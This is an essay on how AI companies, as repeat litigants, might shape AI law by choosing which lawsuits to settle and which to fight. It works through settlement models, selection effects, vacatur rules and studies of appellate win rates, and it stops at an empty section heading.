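# Repeat-Player Advantage and the Shaping of AI Law Through Private Litigation

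## What is a repeat player, and how do private lawsuits make law?

A repeat player is a party that expects many similar lawsuits over time and can plan across all of them. An insurance company is the standard example. A one-shotter, such as a driver who claims against that insurer after being hurt in a crash, rarely goes to court and cares mainly about the outcome of its own case. The legal scholar Marc Galanter drew this distinction in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He thought that repeat players, by settling some disputes and fighting others, could affect which legal rules the courts laid down.

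The large AI companies are defendants in many lawsuits at once, over the books they copied, the false statements their chatbots produced and the injuries that users blame on them. If Galanter was right, these companies may be able to steer the law of AI while it is still forming.

Lawmaking through private lawsuits matters more for AI because there is little legislation. The United States has no federal regulatory framework for AI, as Yu and Hutson point out in *Visible to the Court* (2026), and recent executive orders have rescinded earlier safeguards. Judges have to decide AI cases under existing law on copyright, negligence, privacy and consumer protection. By June 2026 plaintiffs had filed more than 100 suits against AI companies, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). Most were copyright claims, in which the companies rely on fair use, a US defence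 that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts judge fair use by four factors, including harm to the work's market.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter asked how the situation of the parties to a lawsuit changes the way they litigate. His ideal repeat player has been in similar litigation before and expects to be again, has little at stake in any one case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. The one-shotter's claim is either very large relative to the litigant's means, like an accident victim's, or too small to justify the cost of pursuing it, like that of a shopper sold less than the weight they paid for. He treated the two types as ends of a scale. A novelist suing over one book is close to the one-shotter end, and a newspaper group with its own legal department is much nearer the other. Repeat players are usually wealthier, but wealth does not define the category.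 A rich man facing his only criminal trial is a one-shotter, while a destitute alcoholic who is constantly in court is a repeat player without the resources to plan.

Galanter listed nine advantages, and each has an easy counterpart in AI litigation.

| What a repeat player can do | How an AI company could use it |
|---|---|
| Prepare before any dispute arises, by writing the contract and keeping the records | It writes the terms of service that every chatbot user accepts |
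| Build up expertise, keep specialist lawyers and start each new case cheaply | Its lawyers adapt the fair use brief from the last author's suit |
| Get to know the people who run the courts | Its lawyers appear month after month before the judge who handles a dozen similar cases |
| Keep up a reputation as a hard bargainer | It refuses a cheap settlement so that the next claimant asks for less |
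| Play the odds across many cases | It risks a heavy loss in one of twenty injury suits because its average result improves |
| Lobby for better rules | It asks Congress for a copyright exception for training |
| Play for rules in court | It pays the claimant with strong facts and fights the one with weak facts |
| Tell which rules will matter in practice | It gives way on a warning label and saves its effort for a rule on training data |
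| Spend money on making a good rule stick | It cites one favourable ruling in its answer to every demand letter |

A company that writes the contract can use it to keep disputes out of court. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) describes how companies bury an arbitration clause in a standard form and then choose the arbitrator and the procedure. An arbitrator's award does not create precedent, meaning a court decision that later courts must follow (binding precedent) or may follow (persuasive precedent). Yu and Hutson found that AI defendants also repeatedly invoke mandatory arbitration.

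Playing for rules means accepting a worse result in one case to get a better legal rule for later ones. Galanter divided the outcome of a case into a tangible part, usually money, and a rule part. A one-shotter has little reason to give up money for a rule that will help strangers, but a repeat player may do so because the rule will help in its own later cases. He quoted Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of American carmakers, whose dealers could sue them under the Good Faith Act. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it might have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future. It could fight cases where the facts were bad for the dealer and settle the others. Since most dealers cared more about money than about precedent, the courts heard a run of cases that favoured the manufacturers. Galanter expected precedent in general to tend to favour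 repeat players for the same reason.

Galanter offered this as conjecture, and hedged it more than people who cite him tend to remember. Only a small fraction of lawsuits involve a dispute about what the rule is. No company can fight every case, and the managers who decide which to fight may be protecting their own careers. Settlements can act as informal precedent where claimants' lawyers compare notes. A one-shotter can also be a frightening opponent because it has no future dealings to protect. Judges bring their own learning and preferences to a case, whichever side chose to litigate it. And as Grossman and colleagues stress, Galanter never argued that the rich always win. A one-shotter can gain much of the repeat player's advantage through a specialist lawyer or an organisation that regularly handles similar claims.

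### One lawsuit, from complaint to appeal

Suppose an illustrator sues an AI company in a federal court in San Francisco, alleging that it copied 300 of her drawings to train an image generator. If the company pays her to settle before a judge rules on anything, the public record will contain her accusation and a notice that the case is over. If it had paid after her lawyer's first letter, before she sued, there would be no public record.

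The company will probably file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the start because the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. The judge's ruling may be the first written law on a new kind of claim. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) describes *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, an early suit over an AI coding tool, in which a judge dismissed privacy claims in May 2023 because the plaintiffs had not identified the private information at issue. Such a ruling binds only the parties, and other trial judges, even in the same building, may find it persuasive or ignore it. The illustrator can appeal at once if the judge dismisses her whole case, but if the company loses its motion, it must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. If the two sides settle before the ruling, nobody learns whether an illustrator in her position has a claim.

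If the claim survives, each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer questions under oath. The illustrator might then find out what was in the training data. The judge resolves disputes about what the company must produce, mostly in short orders that matter little to anyone else, and a confidentiality order usually covers sensitive material. If the parties settle at this point, the facts stay private.

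Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, which a judge gives when no important fact is in real dispute. The copyright litigation against OpenAI in Manhattan has reached this stage. It is a coordinated proceeding, which groups many separate lawsuits before one judge for pre-trial work. Judge Sidney Stein received a dozen similar cases in April 2025. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. On 6 November he approved the filing of 56 briefs from outsiders. His ruling will not formally bind any other judge, but the outsiders presumably expect other judges to read it closely. If the parties settled the day before such a ruling, everyone else would lose a reasoned answer based on years of evidence.

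When important facts remain in dispute, the case goes to trial, often before a jury. A verdict is a poor source of law because jurors seldom give reasons and their decision binds only the illustrator and the company. But lawyers watch the sums awarded, and a large award changes what the next claimant asks for. Later courts get more use from the judge's explanation of the law to the jury and any written rulings after the verdict. If the parties settle during the trial, the case produces neither a jury award nor these rulings.

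A lawsuit can first produce binding precedent on appeal. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, review the legal questions. If they publish their decision, federal trial courts in those states and later Ninth Circuit panels must follow it until the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. A judge in New York may find the decision persuasive but does not have to follow it. A Supreme Court decision on federal law binds all of these courts. A company that settles while its appeal is pending therefore prevents what would have been the first ruling in the case that other courts had to follow. The trial judge's decision remains in effect unless a court agrees to cancel it, which lawyers call vacatur.

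The illustrator could instead have brought a class action, one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. A judge must approve the settlement of a certified class action, so its terms go on the public record, but the settlement still doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. AI lawsuits over injuries and false statements depend mostly on state law. Each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law, so a company can win on a legal question in Georgia and lose on the same question in California.

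### Lawsuits as regulation

Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that courts are already regulating AI in this way, and that writers on AI governance too often treat lawsuits and regulation as alternatives. She uses "regulation" broadly, for anything that constrains behaviour, intentionally or not. A judge who resolves a dispute over training data has to decide what the law allows, and other companies adjust to the decision. Most of the early cases rest on rules Congress made in the Copyright Act, but she argues that the Act leaves judges to fill in much of its content. Judges created the fair use doctrine, and when Congress added it to the statute in 1976, it intended courts to keep adapting it. She accepts that some rulings regulate more than others, depending on how firm a rule the judge announces and how far later judges feel bound by it.

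Her small sample consisted of fourteen private lawsuits over generative AI filed in American courts by 1 October 2023. She used them to illustrate tendencies, and few had got beyond the opening stages.

She counts attention to concrete facts among the good tendencies of private lawsuits. In *A.T. v. OpenAI*, a privacy suit, the plaintiff described the political views and technical advice he had posted online, which gave the court more specific facts to consider than a general fear of data collection would. Lawsuits also contribute to public debate. One of the artists suing the image-generator company Stability AI testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2023, and thousands of authors signed an open letter while the Authors Guild was suing OpenAI.

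Litigation can also force companies to disclose information. Solow-Niederman's example is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel suit over ChatGPT's output that OpenAI tried to move from state to federal court. The federal judge ordered OpenAI to name each member of one of its corporate entities to establish that the court had jurisdiction. OpenAI withdrew its request and went back to state court, and the information never came out. Solow-Niederman reads the episode as a sign of the demands that courts can make, but it shows at least as well how a defendant can avoid them.

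One drawback of making law through lawsuits is that a judge may base a general rule on unrepresentative facts. Getty Images' complaint against Stability AI included a generated picture of footballers with an unnaturally bent leg, merged arms and a blurry version of Getty's watermark. The watermark matters to a trademark claim, which no other generative AI suit then contained, but it could easily influence a judge's view of the copyright question. A related worry is path dependence, where an early decision shapes later ones that deserved a fresh look. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned a legal search engine trained on short summaries of court decisions. Solow-Niederman feared that later judges would apply its ruling to chatbots without examining the differences, and that companies would start or stop copying because of it.

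She also worried that the early suits were too alike. Most were in the Northern District of California, where many of the technology companies have their headquarters, and two judges there had already treated one point of copyright law in similar terms. Many plaintiffs were established authors, artists or large companies, so people with less money or less obvious financial losses might never get a ruling on their kind of harm. She recommends more lawsuits from a wider range of people, and narrow rulings from the first judges to face a new question. The cases have since shifted towards Manhattan, but with a dozen before Judge Stein, they are, if anything, more concentrated.

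In Solow-Niederman's account, the facts that make law are unrepresentative largely because of timing and coincidence. Galanter adds a party with a motive to make them unrepresentative. If a company can settle with the plaintiff whose facts are damaging and go to judgment against the one whose facts are weak, the cases judges see will be skewed in its favor. Solow-Niederman mentions motives to settle but does not develop the point, though she observes that the same companies and lawyers appear in many of the suits.

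### Do AI companies fit the description?

Yu and Hutson made the broadest count of who litigates over AI. They searched a government archive for federal court opinions up to April 2026 with the words "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages, and kept 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. They set aside 217 about the use of AI in the court process itself, such as a litigant filing an AI-written document. In the remaining 342 opinions, corporations were 40.35% of the plaintiffs and 77.49% of the defendants, while individuals were 43.86% of the plaintiffs and 12.57% of the defendants.

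This nearly reverses the pattern Galanter described in *Afterword* (1975). In the civil courts of Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee, businesses and government bodies had brought 58% of the cases and were defendants in 33%. The typical repeat player then was a plaintiff, often suing over a debt. Percentages from city court filings and from written federal opinions are not strictly comparable, but the shift from plaintiff to defendant is clear. The shift also limits the company's control, because a defendant can choose whom to offer a settlement and whom to fight, but not who sues it.

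The count is seriously limited for the present question because Yu and Hutson recorded types of party, not how often the same company returned to court. Their corporate defendants include a railway and a dental software firm, and only 44 of the 342 opinions concerned generative AI. The count also has a selection effect because it omits disputes that settled before any judge wrote an opinion, which are the cases in which a repeat player might have paid to avoid a ruling.

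News reports about individual companies fill part of the gap. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. These were in addition to the copyright cases in Manhattan. Anthropic agreed to pay a group of authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and faces two suits from music publishers, according to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026). Textbook writers filed a proposed class action against Meta, which was already in litigation with other authors (Law360, *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*, 2026). Two publishers and a group of authors brought three similar suits against the companies behind the chatbot Grok (Law360, *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*,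 2026).

The companies expect more such claims. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that Google is "and will continue to be" subject to them, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic tell investors the AI copyright claims are real* (PayAuthors, 2026). PayAuthors is a site aimed at authors with possible claims, but it quotes Alphabet directly. Alphabet's wording is very close to Galanter's phrase about a party that "anticipates repeated litigation".

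The largest AI companies have the history, the expectation and the money, but the remaining part of Galanter's definition, low stakes in any one case, fits them unevenly. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was about 0.16% of the $965 billion valuation that Music Business Worldwide reported in 2026, although the company was worth far less when it agreed to pay. One user's injury claim is usually smaller still. The stakes are much higher in a case that could produce a binding decision that training is not fair use, because that decision could affect most of what these companies sell. The newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* that Anthropic's share prospectus defends fair use and warns investors about copyright liability. In such a case, the company has as much at stake as any one-shotter. But most of its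 potential loss would come from the rule the court sets, which gives it a strong reason to care which plaintiff reaches an appeals court first.

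## How can settling some cases and fighting others change the law?

A company that wants to shape the law through settlements needs a reason to pay some claimants and fight others. The usual economic model of settlement doesn't initially include such a reason. In the model, each side compares a settlement with what it expects from a trial. *AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) credits the model to William Landes, John Gould and Steven Shavell, who developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s.

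### The standard model of settlement

Call the plaintiff's chance of winning *p* and the sum at stake *J*. A plaintiff who goes to trial can expect *pJ* on average, minus legal costs, and will accept any settlement above that. The defendant can expect to pay *pJ* plus its own legal costs, and will agree to any settlement below that. A settlement *S* is possible when

*pJ* − plaintiff's costs ≤ *S* ≤ *pJ* + defendant's costs

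Suppose a claim is worth $1 million and a trial costs each side $100,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, the plaintiff will accept anything over $400,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $600,000. The $200,000 gap is what they save together by avoiding a trial, and it's the same whether the claim is strong or weak. Two sides who agree about the odds should therefore always settle.

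In this model, trials happen because the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant. With these figures, their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning have to differ by more than 20 percentage points. Thompson predicts that generative AI will lead to more trials, because cheaper legal work leaves less to save by settling. If each side's costs fell to $50,000, the estimates would only have to differ by more than 10 points.

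### Adding the value of precedent

Now suppose the defendant is a company that expects fifty similar claims later, each for $1 million. If the first plaintiff wins, the company's chance of losing each later claim rises by 20 percentage points, and if the company wins, it falls by the same amount. Twenty per cent of $50 million is $10 million, so the precedent will raise or lower the company's expected losses by $10 million. It doesn't matter much whether the later claims go to trial, because settlement amounts depend on the chance of losing at trial. If the company settles the first claim, its chance of losing the later ones doesn't change. The first plaintiff has only one claim and gains nothing from the precedent.

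In millions of dollars, the company's expected cost of going to trial is now

*p* + 0.1 + 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 9.9

The plaintiff will still accept anything above *p* − 0.1. The two amounts are equal when *p* is 49%.

| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the company pays, ignoring later claims | Most the company pays, counting later claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
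| 20% | $0.10m | $0.30m | −$5.70m | Trial |
| 40% | $0.30m | $0.50m | −$1.50m | Trial |
| 49% | $0.39m | $0.59m | $0.39m | Either |
| 60% | $0.50m | $0.70m | $2.70m | Settlement |
| 80% | $0.70m | $0.90m | $6.90m | Settlement |

A negative figure means that someone would have to pay the company to give up its trial. Below 49% the company fights, even though settling would be cheaper if this were its only case. Above 49% it settles, and would pay far more than the claim is worth if it had to.

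If such plaintiffs' chances of winning were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only those with a chance below 49% would go to trial, and they would win about 24.5% of the time, compared with half if every claim were tried. The published decisions would make this kind of claim look much weaker than it is. Plaintiffs would probably drop claims with less than a 10% chance of winning, since a trial would cost more than it could be expected to bring in. If they all did so, plaintiffs would win 29.5% of the tried cases, compared with 55% if all the remaining claims were tried.

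Avraham and Rosen-Zvi (2025), in *The Problem of Biased Precedents*, argue that corporations and government bodies systematically choose which cases to settle and which to fight, and that this makes the law drift in their favour. The facts of the chosen cases can also affect what a judge says about the law. Shahshahani, in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, models a court that may distort a rule to avoid a hardship the rule doesn't account for, and finds that litigators can exploit this when they select cases. An AI company would presumably prefer that a court first consider the duties of chatbot makers in a suit by a careless investor rather than one by a dead teenager's parents.

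### When the advantage disappears

The company can choose which cases reach judgment in this example because the plaintiff doesn't care about the later claims. If one organisation backs all the claimants, however, the plaintiff's side also stands to gain or lose $10 million from the precedent. A trial is then worth 21*p* − 10.1 to the plaintiff's side, while the company's expected cost is still 21*p* − 9.9. The gap is again $200,000 at every level of *p*. When the plaintiff has an 80% chance, the company will pay up to $6.9 million, but the plaintiff's side wants at least $6.7 million. When the chance is 20%, the plaintiff's side would rather drop the case than risk a bad precedent, so the company can no longer push weak cases to judgment.

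Trials could still happen if the two sides disagreed about the odds. With so much at stake for both, a difference of just under one percentage point between their estimates would be enough, compared with 20 points in the standard model. There might be many more trials, but they would involve strong claims as well as weak ones.

The advantage can also disappear when only one side cares about precedent. Marco and Walsh (2006), in *Bargaining in the shadow of precedent*, modelled a patent owner who licenses one invention to many firms. If a court upholds the patent, the owner can charge all of them more, and if the court strikes it down, the owner loses all the royalties. Suppose full royalties would be $100 million and everyone gives the patent a 60% chance of surviving. The firms will already have bargained their total payments down to about $60 million. A win would add $40 million and a loss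 would cost $60 million. Weighted by probability, each comes to $24 million, so they cancel out. The owner has far more at stake than any one firm, but on average gains nothing from a ruling. Marco and Walsh found that unequal stakes had little effect on how often cases went to trial or on who won.

Their argument shows that the example of the fifty claims assumes a ruling moves the later odds by 20 points, however predictable the ruling was. Suppose everyone knew that the first plaintiff had a 30% chance of winning and that the later claimants had the same case. Because a defence win would be expected, it might lower the later odds by only 12 points, while a plaintiff's win might raise them by 28. Weighted by their likelihood, these changes cancel out, so the company would expect to gain nothing from a precedent and would settle.

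Fighting weak cases therefore helps a repeat player only if people later give a win more weight than it deserves. This can happen when outsiders can't tell how weak the case was, or when a judge announces a broad rule in a weak case and later judges apply it to stronger ones, as Solow-Niederman feared they would with the *Thomson Reuters* ruling. I expect both to be common in a new area of law, where there are few earlier decisions to compare.

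Bernhardt and Lee (2014), in *Trial Incentives in Sequential Litigation*, found that even when everyone has the same information, a company may have reason to fight a case because a win could persuade later claimants not to sue. This works only if the win lowers their odds so far that a lawsuit is no longer worth its cost, and if they would still have sued after a settlement. The company's savings must also exceed both sides' trial costs in the first case. Much of the saving comes from avoiding document requests and expert witnesses, which a defendant has to pay for even in cases that later settle. A win is worth still more to a company that faces meritless claims it can't cheaply tell apart from good ones, because it deters both. After the surgical robot maker Intuitive Surgical won a negligence trial in 2013, a market analyst said the victory could "deter additional suits".

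### Priest and Klein's 50% prediction

The example of the fifty claims suggests testing whether plaintiffs lose most of the cases that repeat players take to trial. The selection effect, the difference between the disputes that reach judgment and all disputes, complicates this test. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the best-known account of the effect.

Klerman and Lee (2025) explain the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. For road accidents, it places each case on a line according to how carelessly the defendant drove. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the plaintiff should win every case beyond it. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where the case falls, and their estimates contain random errors.

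The same error matters much more near the standard. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard, giving it a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. They disagree by 34 percentage points, and with the costs in the earlier example they would go to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the plaintiff would put its chance at about 2% and the defendant would put it at about 0.1%, so they would settle.

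Trials therefore tend to involve close cases, which each side wins about half the time. Priest and Klein predicted that the plaintiffs' win rate at trial would move towards 50% as the parties' estimates became more accurate, whether the law favoured plaintiffs or defendants. If a court made it easier to sue careless drivers, the parties would settle the claims that had become easy to win and go to trial over a new set of close ones.

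The prediction requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A defendant with more to lose than the plaintiff will pay to settle any case it might plausibly lose, and will go to trial mainly when it is confident of winning. Plaintiffs should then win fewer than half of the trials. If plaintiffs have more at stake, they should win more than half.

Unlike the example of the fifty claims, Priest and Klein's version of unequal stakes includes the extra cost of a loss but no extra benefit from a win. Suppose a loss would cost the company an additional $10 million and a win would save it nothing on later claims. If a plaintiff saw an even chance of winning, the case would go to trial only if the company put that chance below about 3%. The company would win nearly all of its trials, but it would have very few. A company has reason to seek trials only if a favourable precedent is also worth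 something to it.

Klerman and Lee conclude that the basic idea of selection has held up much better than the 50% figure. Their best evidence comes from a study by Studdert and Mello, who had experts review medical malpractice files, including those of settled cases. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. But a study of New York City injury cases found almost no selection, since settlements closely matched what plaintiffs could expect from trials. *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999) tested the full model, including unequal stakes, and found that it fitted four of six types of case.

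The 50% prediction applies best when nearly all cases settle, but probably only about two-thirds of American cases do. Priest and Klein inferred that 99% settled because only about 1% went to trial, but judges also end many cases by ruling on motions.

A low win rate for plaintiffs is also weak evidence that a company is playing for rules. The malpractice results fit the theory of unequal stakes, because a doctor has a reputation to protect, but doctors also know more than patients about what went wrong. Defendants who know they are liable have good reason to settle, while those who know they aren't will refuse, so the tried cases will favour defendants even if none of them cares about precedent. An AI company knows what it trained on and what its safety tests found, so it would probably win a large share of its trials for this reason alone. Win rates can also mislead in the other direction.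 Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, notes Albiston's suggestion that repeat players can lose individual disputes while the precedents move their way.

### Does litigation make the law more efficient?

An older theory gives a more optimistic account of how litigants change the law. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest argued separately that lawsuits push judge-made law towards efficient rules, meaning rules that put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

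Suppose a chatbot maker could prevent a certain harm for $1 million, while its users would have to spend $5 million between them to avoid it. A rule that leaves the loss with the users is inefficient, and they have up to $5 million to gain by overturning it. If the rule put the loss on the company instead, the company would have only $1 million to gain by overturning it. More people should therefore challenge the inefficient rule than the efficient one, and a rule that nobody challenges tends to stay. Priest thought the law would become more efficient this way even if judges decided cases at random, because courts would keep reopening inefficient rules and leave efficient ones alone.

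The argument works only if those who would benefit from a better rule are willing to litigate for it. Rubin (1982) argues in *Common Law and Statute Law* that parties with an interest in precedent keep litigating inefficient rules until they change. When both sides have such an interest, the side with more to gain should eventually prevail. But each chatbot user bears only a tiny part of the $5 million, and a user who has already been hurt will usually take a settlement. The company bears the whole $1 million and expects to be back in court. If only the company litigates for the rule it wants, the law will move in its favour even though the result is wasteful. If neither side cares about precedent, the old rule probably survives, good or bad. Rubin accepted that the law would be efficient in some areas and inefficient in others.

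Thompson relies on the optimistic theory when he predicts that cheaper legal work will make accident law improve faster. More trials would help if both sides chose which cases to fight, but they would do little about a company that selects its cases. In the fifty-claim example, halving both sides' trial costs would raise the point at which the company settles only from 49% to 49.5%.

### How to avoid or erase a ruling

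A company can most easily avoid a bad precedent by settling before the judge rules. Except in class actions and a few other kinds of case, it doesn't have to explain to anyone why it is paying. *Precedent Lost* observes that courts and federal policy favour settlement with little regard for the precedent that may be lost. Precedent is a "mere byproduct" on the view that lawsuits exist to resolve disputes.

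A company that settles during an appeal leaves behind a trial judge's opinion that other plaintiffs can cite, so it may want the judgment cancelled (vacatur) as part of the deal.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994) made this much harder in the federal courts. A lender and the owner of an Idaho shopping mall disagreed about whether a bankruptcy rule still existed. The lender lost in the Ninth Circuit and persuaded the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the two sides then settled. The lender asked the justices to cancel the Ninth Circuit's judgment, and they unanimously refused because the lender had chosen to give up its chance of overturning the judgment on appeal when it settled. Justice Scalia quoted an earlier opinion that precedents "are not merely the property of private litigants". The lender also argued that canceling judgments encourages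 settlement, but Scalia replied that it could discourage early settlement, since some parties would risk a judgment if they knew they could erase a loss.

In the example of the fifty claims, suppose the company could cancel any loss by paying the plaintiff the $1 million award, and that a cancelled ruling had no effect on later cases. The company would keep the $10 million benefit of a win and escape the $10 million cost of a loss, so it would fight every case in which the plaintiff's chance was below 98%. Even if plaintiffs charged an extra $5 million for their agreement, it would fight up to about 65%. Plaintiffs would win many of these trials, but every precedent left standing would favour the company. The advocacy group Public Justice, which filed a brief in *U.S. Bancorp*, says in its account of the case that the old practice of routine vacatur let "wealthy, repeat litigants" control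 how the law developed.

A court can still vacate, or cancel, a judgment when the dispute is ended by chance events or by the side that won in the lower court (National Law Journal, 2006). After a settlement, the losing side must show exceptional circumstances to have the judgment vacated, and a clause in the agreement asking for this isn't enough. The D.C. Circuit (2005) applied the rule when it dismissed a settled appeal but left the trial court's judgment in place. In *ATSI Communications v. The Shaar Fund, Ltd* (2008), the Second Circuit held that the rule applied even though the parties had made vacatur a condition of their settlement.

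Parties can sometimes use the exception. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes an insurance dispute in which the Eleventh Circuit twice sent the parties to mediation. They agreed to settle if the trial court cancelled its rulings, and when the trial judge refused, the Eleventh Circuit cancelled them itself. *U.S. Bancorp* also allows an appeals court to send a request to cancel a ruling back to the trial judge. State courts, which hear many of the injury claims against AI companies, have their own rules on cancelling rulings. Under *U.S. Bancorp*, a company can also still settle before there is a judgment to cancel.

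Confidential settlements hide the amount paid and often the documents that the plaintiff obtained, so the next claimant's lawyer has to start again without knowing what the last claim was worth. In Bernhardt and Lee's model, later plaintiffs learn from trials but not from settlements. Secrecy helps make that assumption true, because a large public payment would suggest that the company expected to lose.

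An arbitration clause applies to people who accepted the company's terms, such as chatbot users, but usually not to an author whose book the company copied without asking. Arbitration alone doesn't tilt precedent in the company's favor, because the company also gives up the rulings it would have won. But the company can choose when to enforce its clause, so it could send strong claims to arbitration and leave weak ones in court, though a judge may not let it switch to arbitration partway through a case.

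### What can go wrong for the company

The company has to estimate its chances accurately. In the example of the fifty claims, suppose it thinks a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning when the true figure is 60%. It goes to trial expecting to come out $1.5 million ahead, when on average it will lose $2.7 million. It could have settled for as little as $500,000. Even if the 40% estimate is correct, the company still has a 40% chance of losing $11.1 million. Early AI cases are especially hard to predict because there are few previous rulings.

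Plaintiffs can also refuse to settle. Some want a public finding that the company did wrong, which no payment can replace. Others know how much the company fears a precedent and hold out for more money. A plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning a $1 million claim should accept anything above $500,000, but the company would pay up to $2.7 million. If they split the difference, the plaintiff gets $1.6 million.

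Settlements on that scale will attract more claims if people hear about them. Lawyers will look for clients with similar facts, and the company will have to pay to settle each strong claim, because any of them could produce the ruling it wants to avoid. More claims also make a bad precedent more expensive, so the next plaintiff can ask for more. Losing at trial can also attract claims. Bernhardt and Lee cite a RAND study which found that asbestos claims had grown to 44% of federal product liability cases by 1986, probably in part because earlier plaintiffs had won.

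A company that wins before a trial judge needs an appeal to turn the win into binding precedent, but it can't appeal a case it has won. Only the losing plaintiff can, and a plaintiff with a weak claim and no money left may give up. A company that picks weak opponents is therefore more likely to win but less likely to get a binding precedent from the win.

A trial ruling can still be worth fighting for if other judges find it persuasive. Suppose it moved the odds in the fifty later claims by only 2 points instead of 20. The precedent would then be worth $1 million, and the company would fight when the plaintiff's chance was below 40%, instead of 49%. The company would settle every case only if the precedent were worth less than $200,000, the combined cost of the trial.

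## Do repeat players win more often, and do the rules move their way?

People who cite Galanter often merge the claim that repeat players win more of their cases with the claim that legal rules come to favour them. Changes in the rules affect even people who never go to court. A company can win nine cases on their facts without changing the law, then lose a tenth on a legal question that matters for years.

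In his 1999 review of the research, Epp treated the two claims separately. He described the finding that organisations beat individuals as one of the most stable in the study of law and society. For the claim that precedents favour repeat players, he cited only one study, Catherine Albiston's work on a family leave law.

### Who wins on appeal

Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, sampled 5,904 cases from sixteen state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. They sorted the litigants into five classes and measured how often the stronger side won. Its advantage averaged 5%, which they called rather small. The advantage appeared across different types of case, periods and kinds of legal representation.

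Appeals courts usually uphold the decision they are reviewing, so a raw win rate depends heavily on who lost at trial and appealed. Wheeler and colleagues corrected for this with an index of net advantage. If businesses win 35% of the appeals they bring, and people who appeal against businesses win 30%, businesses have a net advantage of 5 points. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) collected net advantage scores from earlier studies.

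| Court | National government | Large businesses | Other businesses | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | – | +6.4 | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| Three federal appeals courts, 1986 | +45.1 | +5.9 | +1.6 | −18.2 |
| U.S. Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 | −19.3 | −11.9 | −17.4 |
| Supreme Court of Canada | +20.4 | +15.0 | −5.9 | −9.6 |
| Philippine Supreme Court, 1961–1986 | −10.8 (all levels) | – | −9.1 (all businesses) | +13.7 |

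The national government does very well everywhere except the Philippines, but the scores for large businesses range from +15.0 to −19.3. In the U.S. Supreme Court, poor people did better when the justices were liberal, and businesses did better when they were conservative. Stacia Haynie, who studied the Philippine court, suggested that judges in developing countries may favour weaker parties to build public support for the courts.

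Songer and colleagues then studied the federal appeals courts over a much longer period, using a random sample of published decisions from every circuit for each year from 1925 to 1988. Court opinions rarely show how rich a party is or how often it has been in court, so the researchers assumed that individuals were usually weaker than businesses, and businesses weaker than governments. As a check, they looked up the individuals in 30 cases from 1988 and found that none had appeared in these courts during the previous five years.

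The researchers divided the 64 years into five political periods, including the New Deal and the liberal Warren Court. The stronger parties' advantage stayed steady across these periods and remained when the researchers controlled for the judges' ideology. But governments account for much of it. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert (1999) reports that the federal government won 51.3% of the appeals it brought, compared with 45.5% for state and local governments, 30.8% for businesses and 26.1% for individuals.

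The relevant gap for AI companies is the one between businesses and individuals, which is less than five points. This may understate businesses' advantage, because they probably face governments and other businesses more often than individuals do. In the 1986 study of three circuits, which also covered unpublished decisions, businesses were nearly 20 points ahead of individuals on the net index. But neither figure shows how a frequently sued company compares with an equally large one that is rarely sued.

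Donald Farole re-examined the question in five state supreme courts in 1999. According to Epp, he confirmed that individuals did poorly against organisations and governments. Farole's win rates for governments were consistent with those of Songer and colleagues, but he thought governments might win because they are special litigants, in which case their success would be weak evidence about repeat players in general. Lempert suggests that judges, as part of the governing establishment, may share a government lawyer's sense of the public interest. Government lawyers also earn nothing extra by appealing, and losing may hurt their careers, so they have reason to drop weak appeals. Many have too many cases to appeal them all. A company with hundreds of lawsuits might drop its weakest appeals for the same reason, without any plan to shape precedent.

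These studies also measure only who won. Songer and colleagues counted an appellant as the winner if the court reversed or vacated the decision below, whether the opinion announced a broad or narrow doctrine. A business that won because the other side missed a deadline counted the same as one that won a new defence for its whole industry. Lempert points out that the stronger parties could win most appeals but set few important precedents, while their opponents' rarer victories changed the law.

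### What a falling win rate can hide

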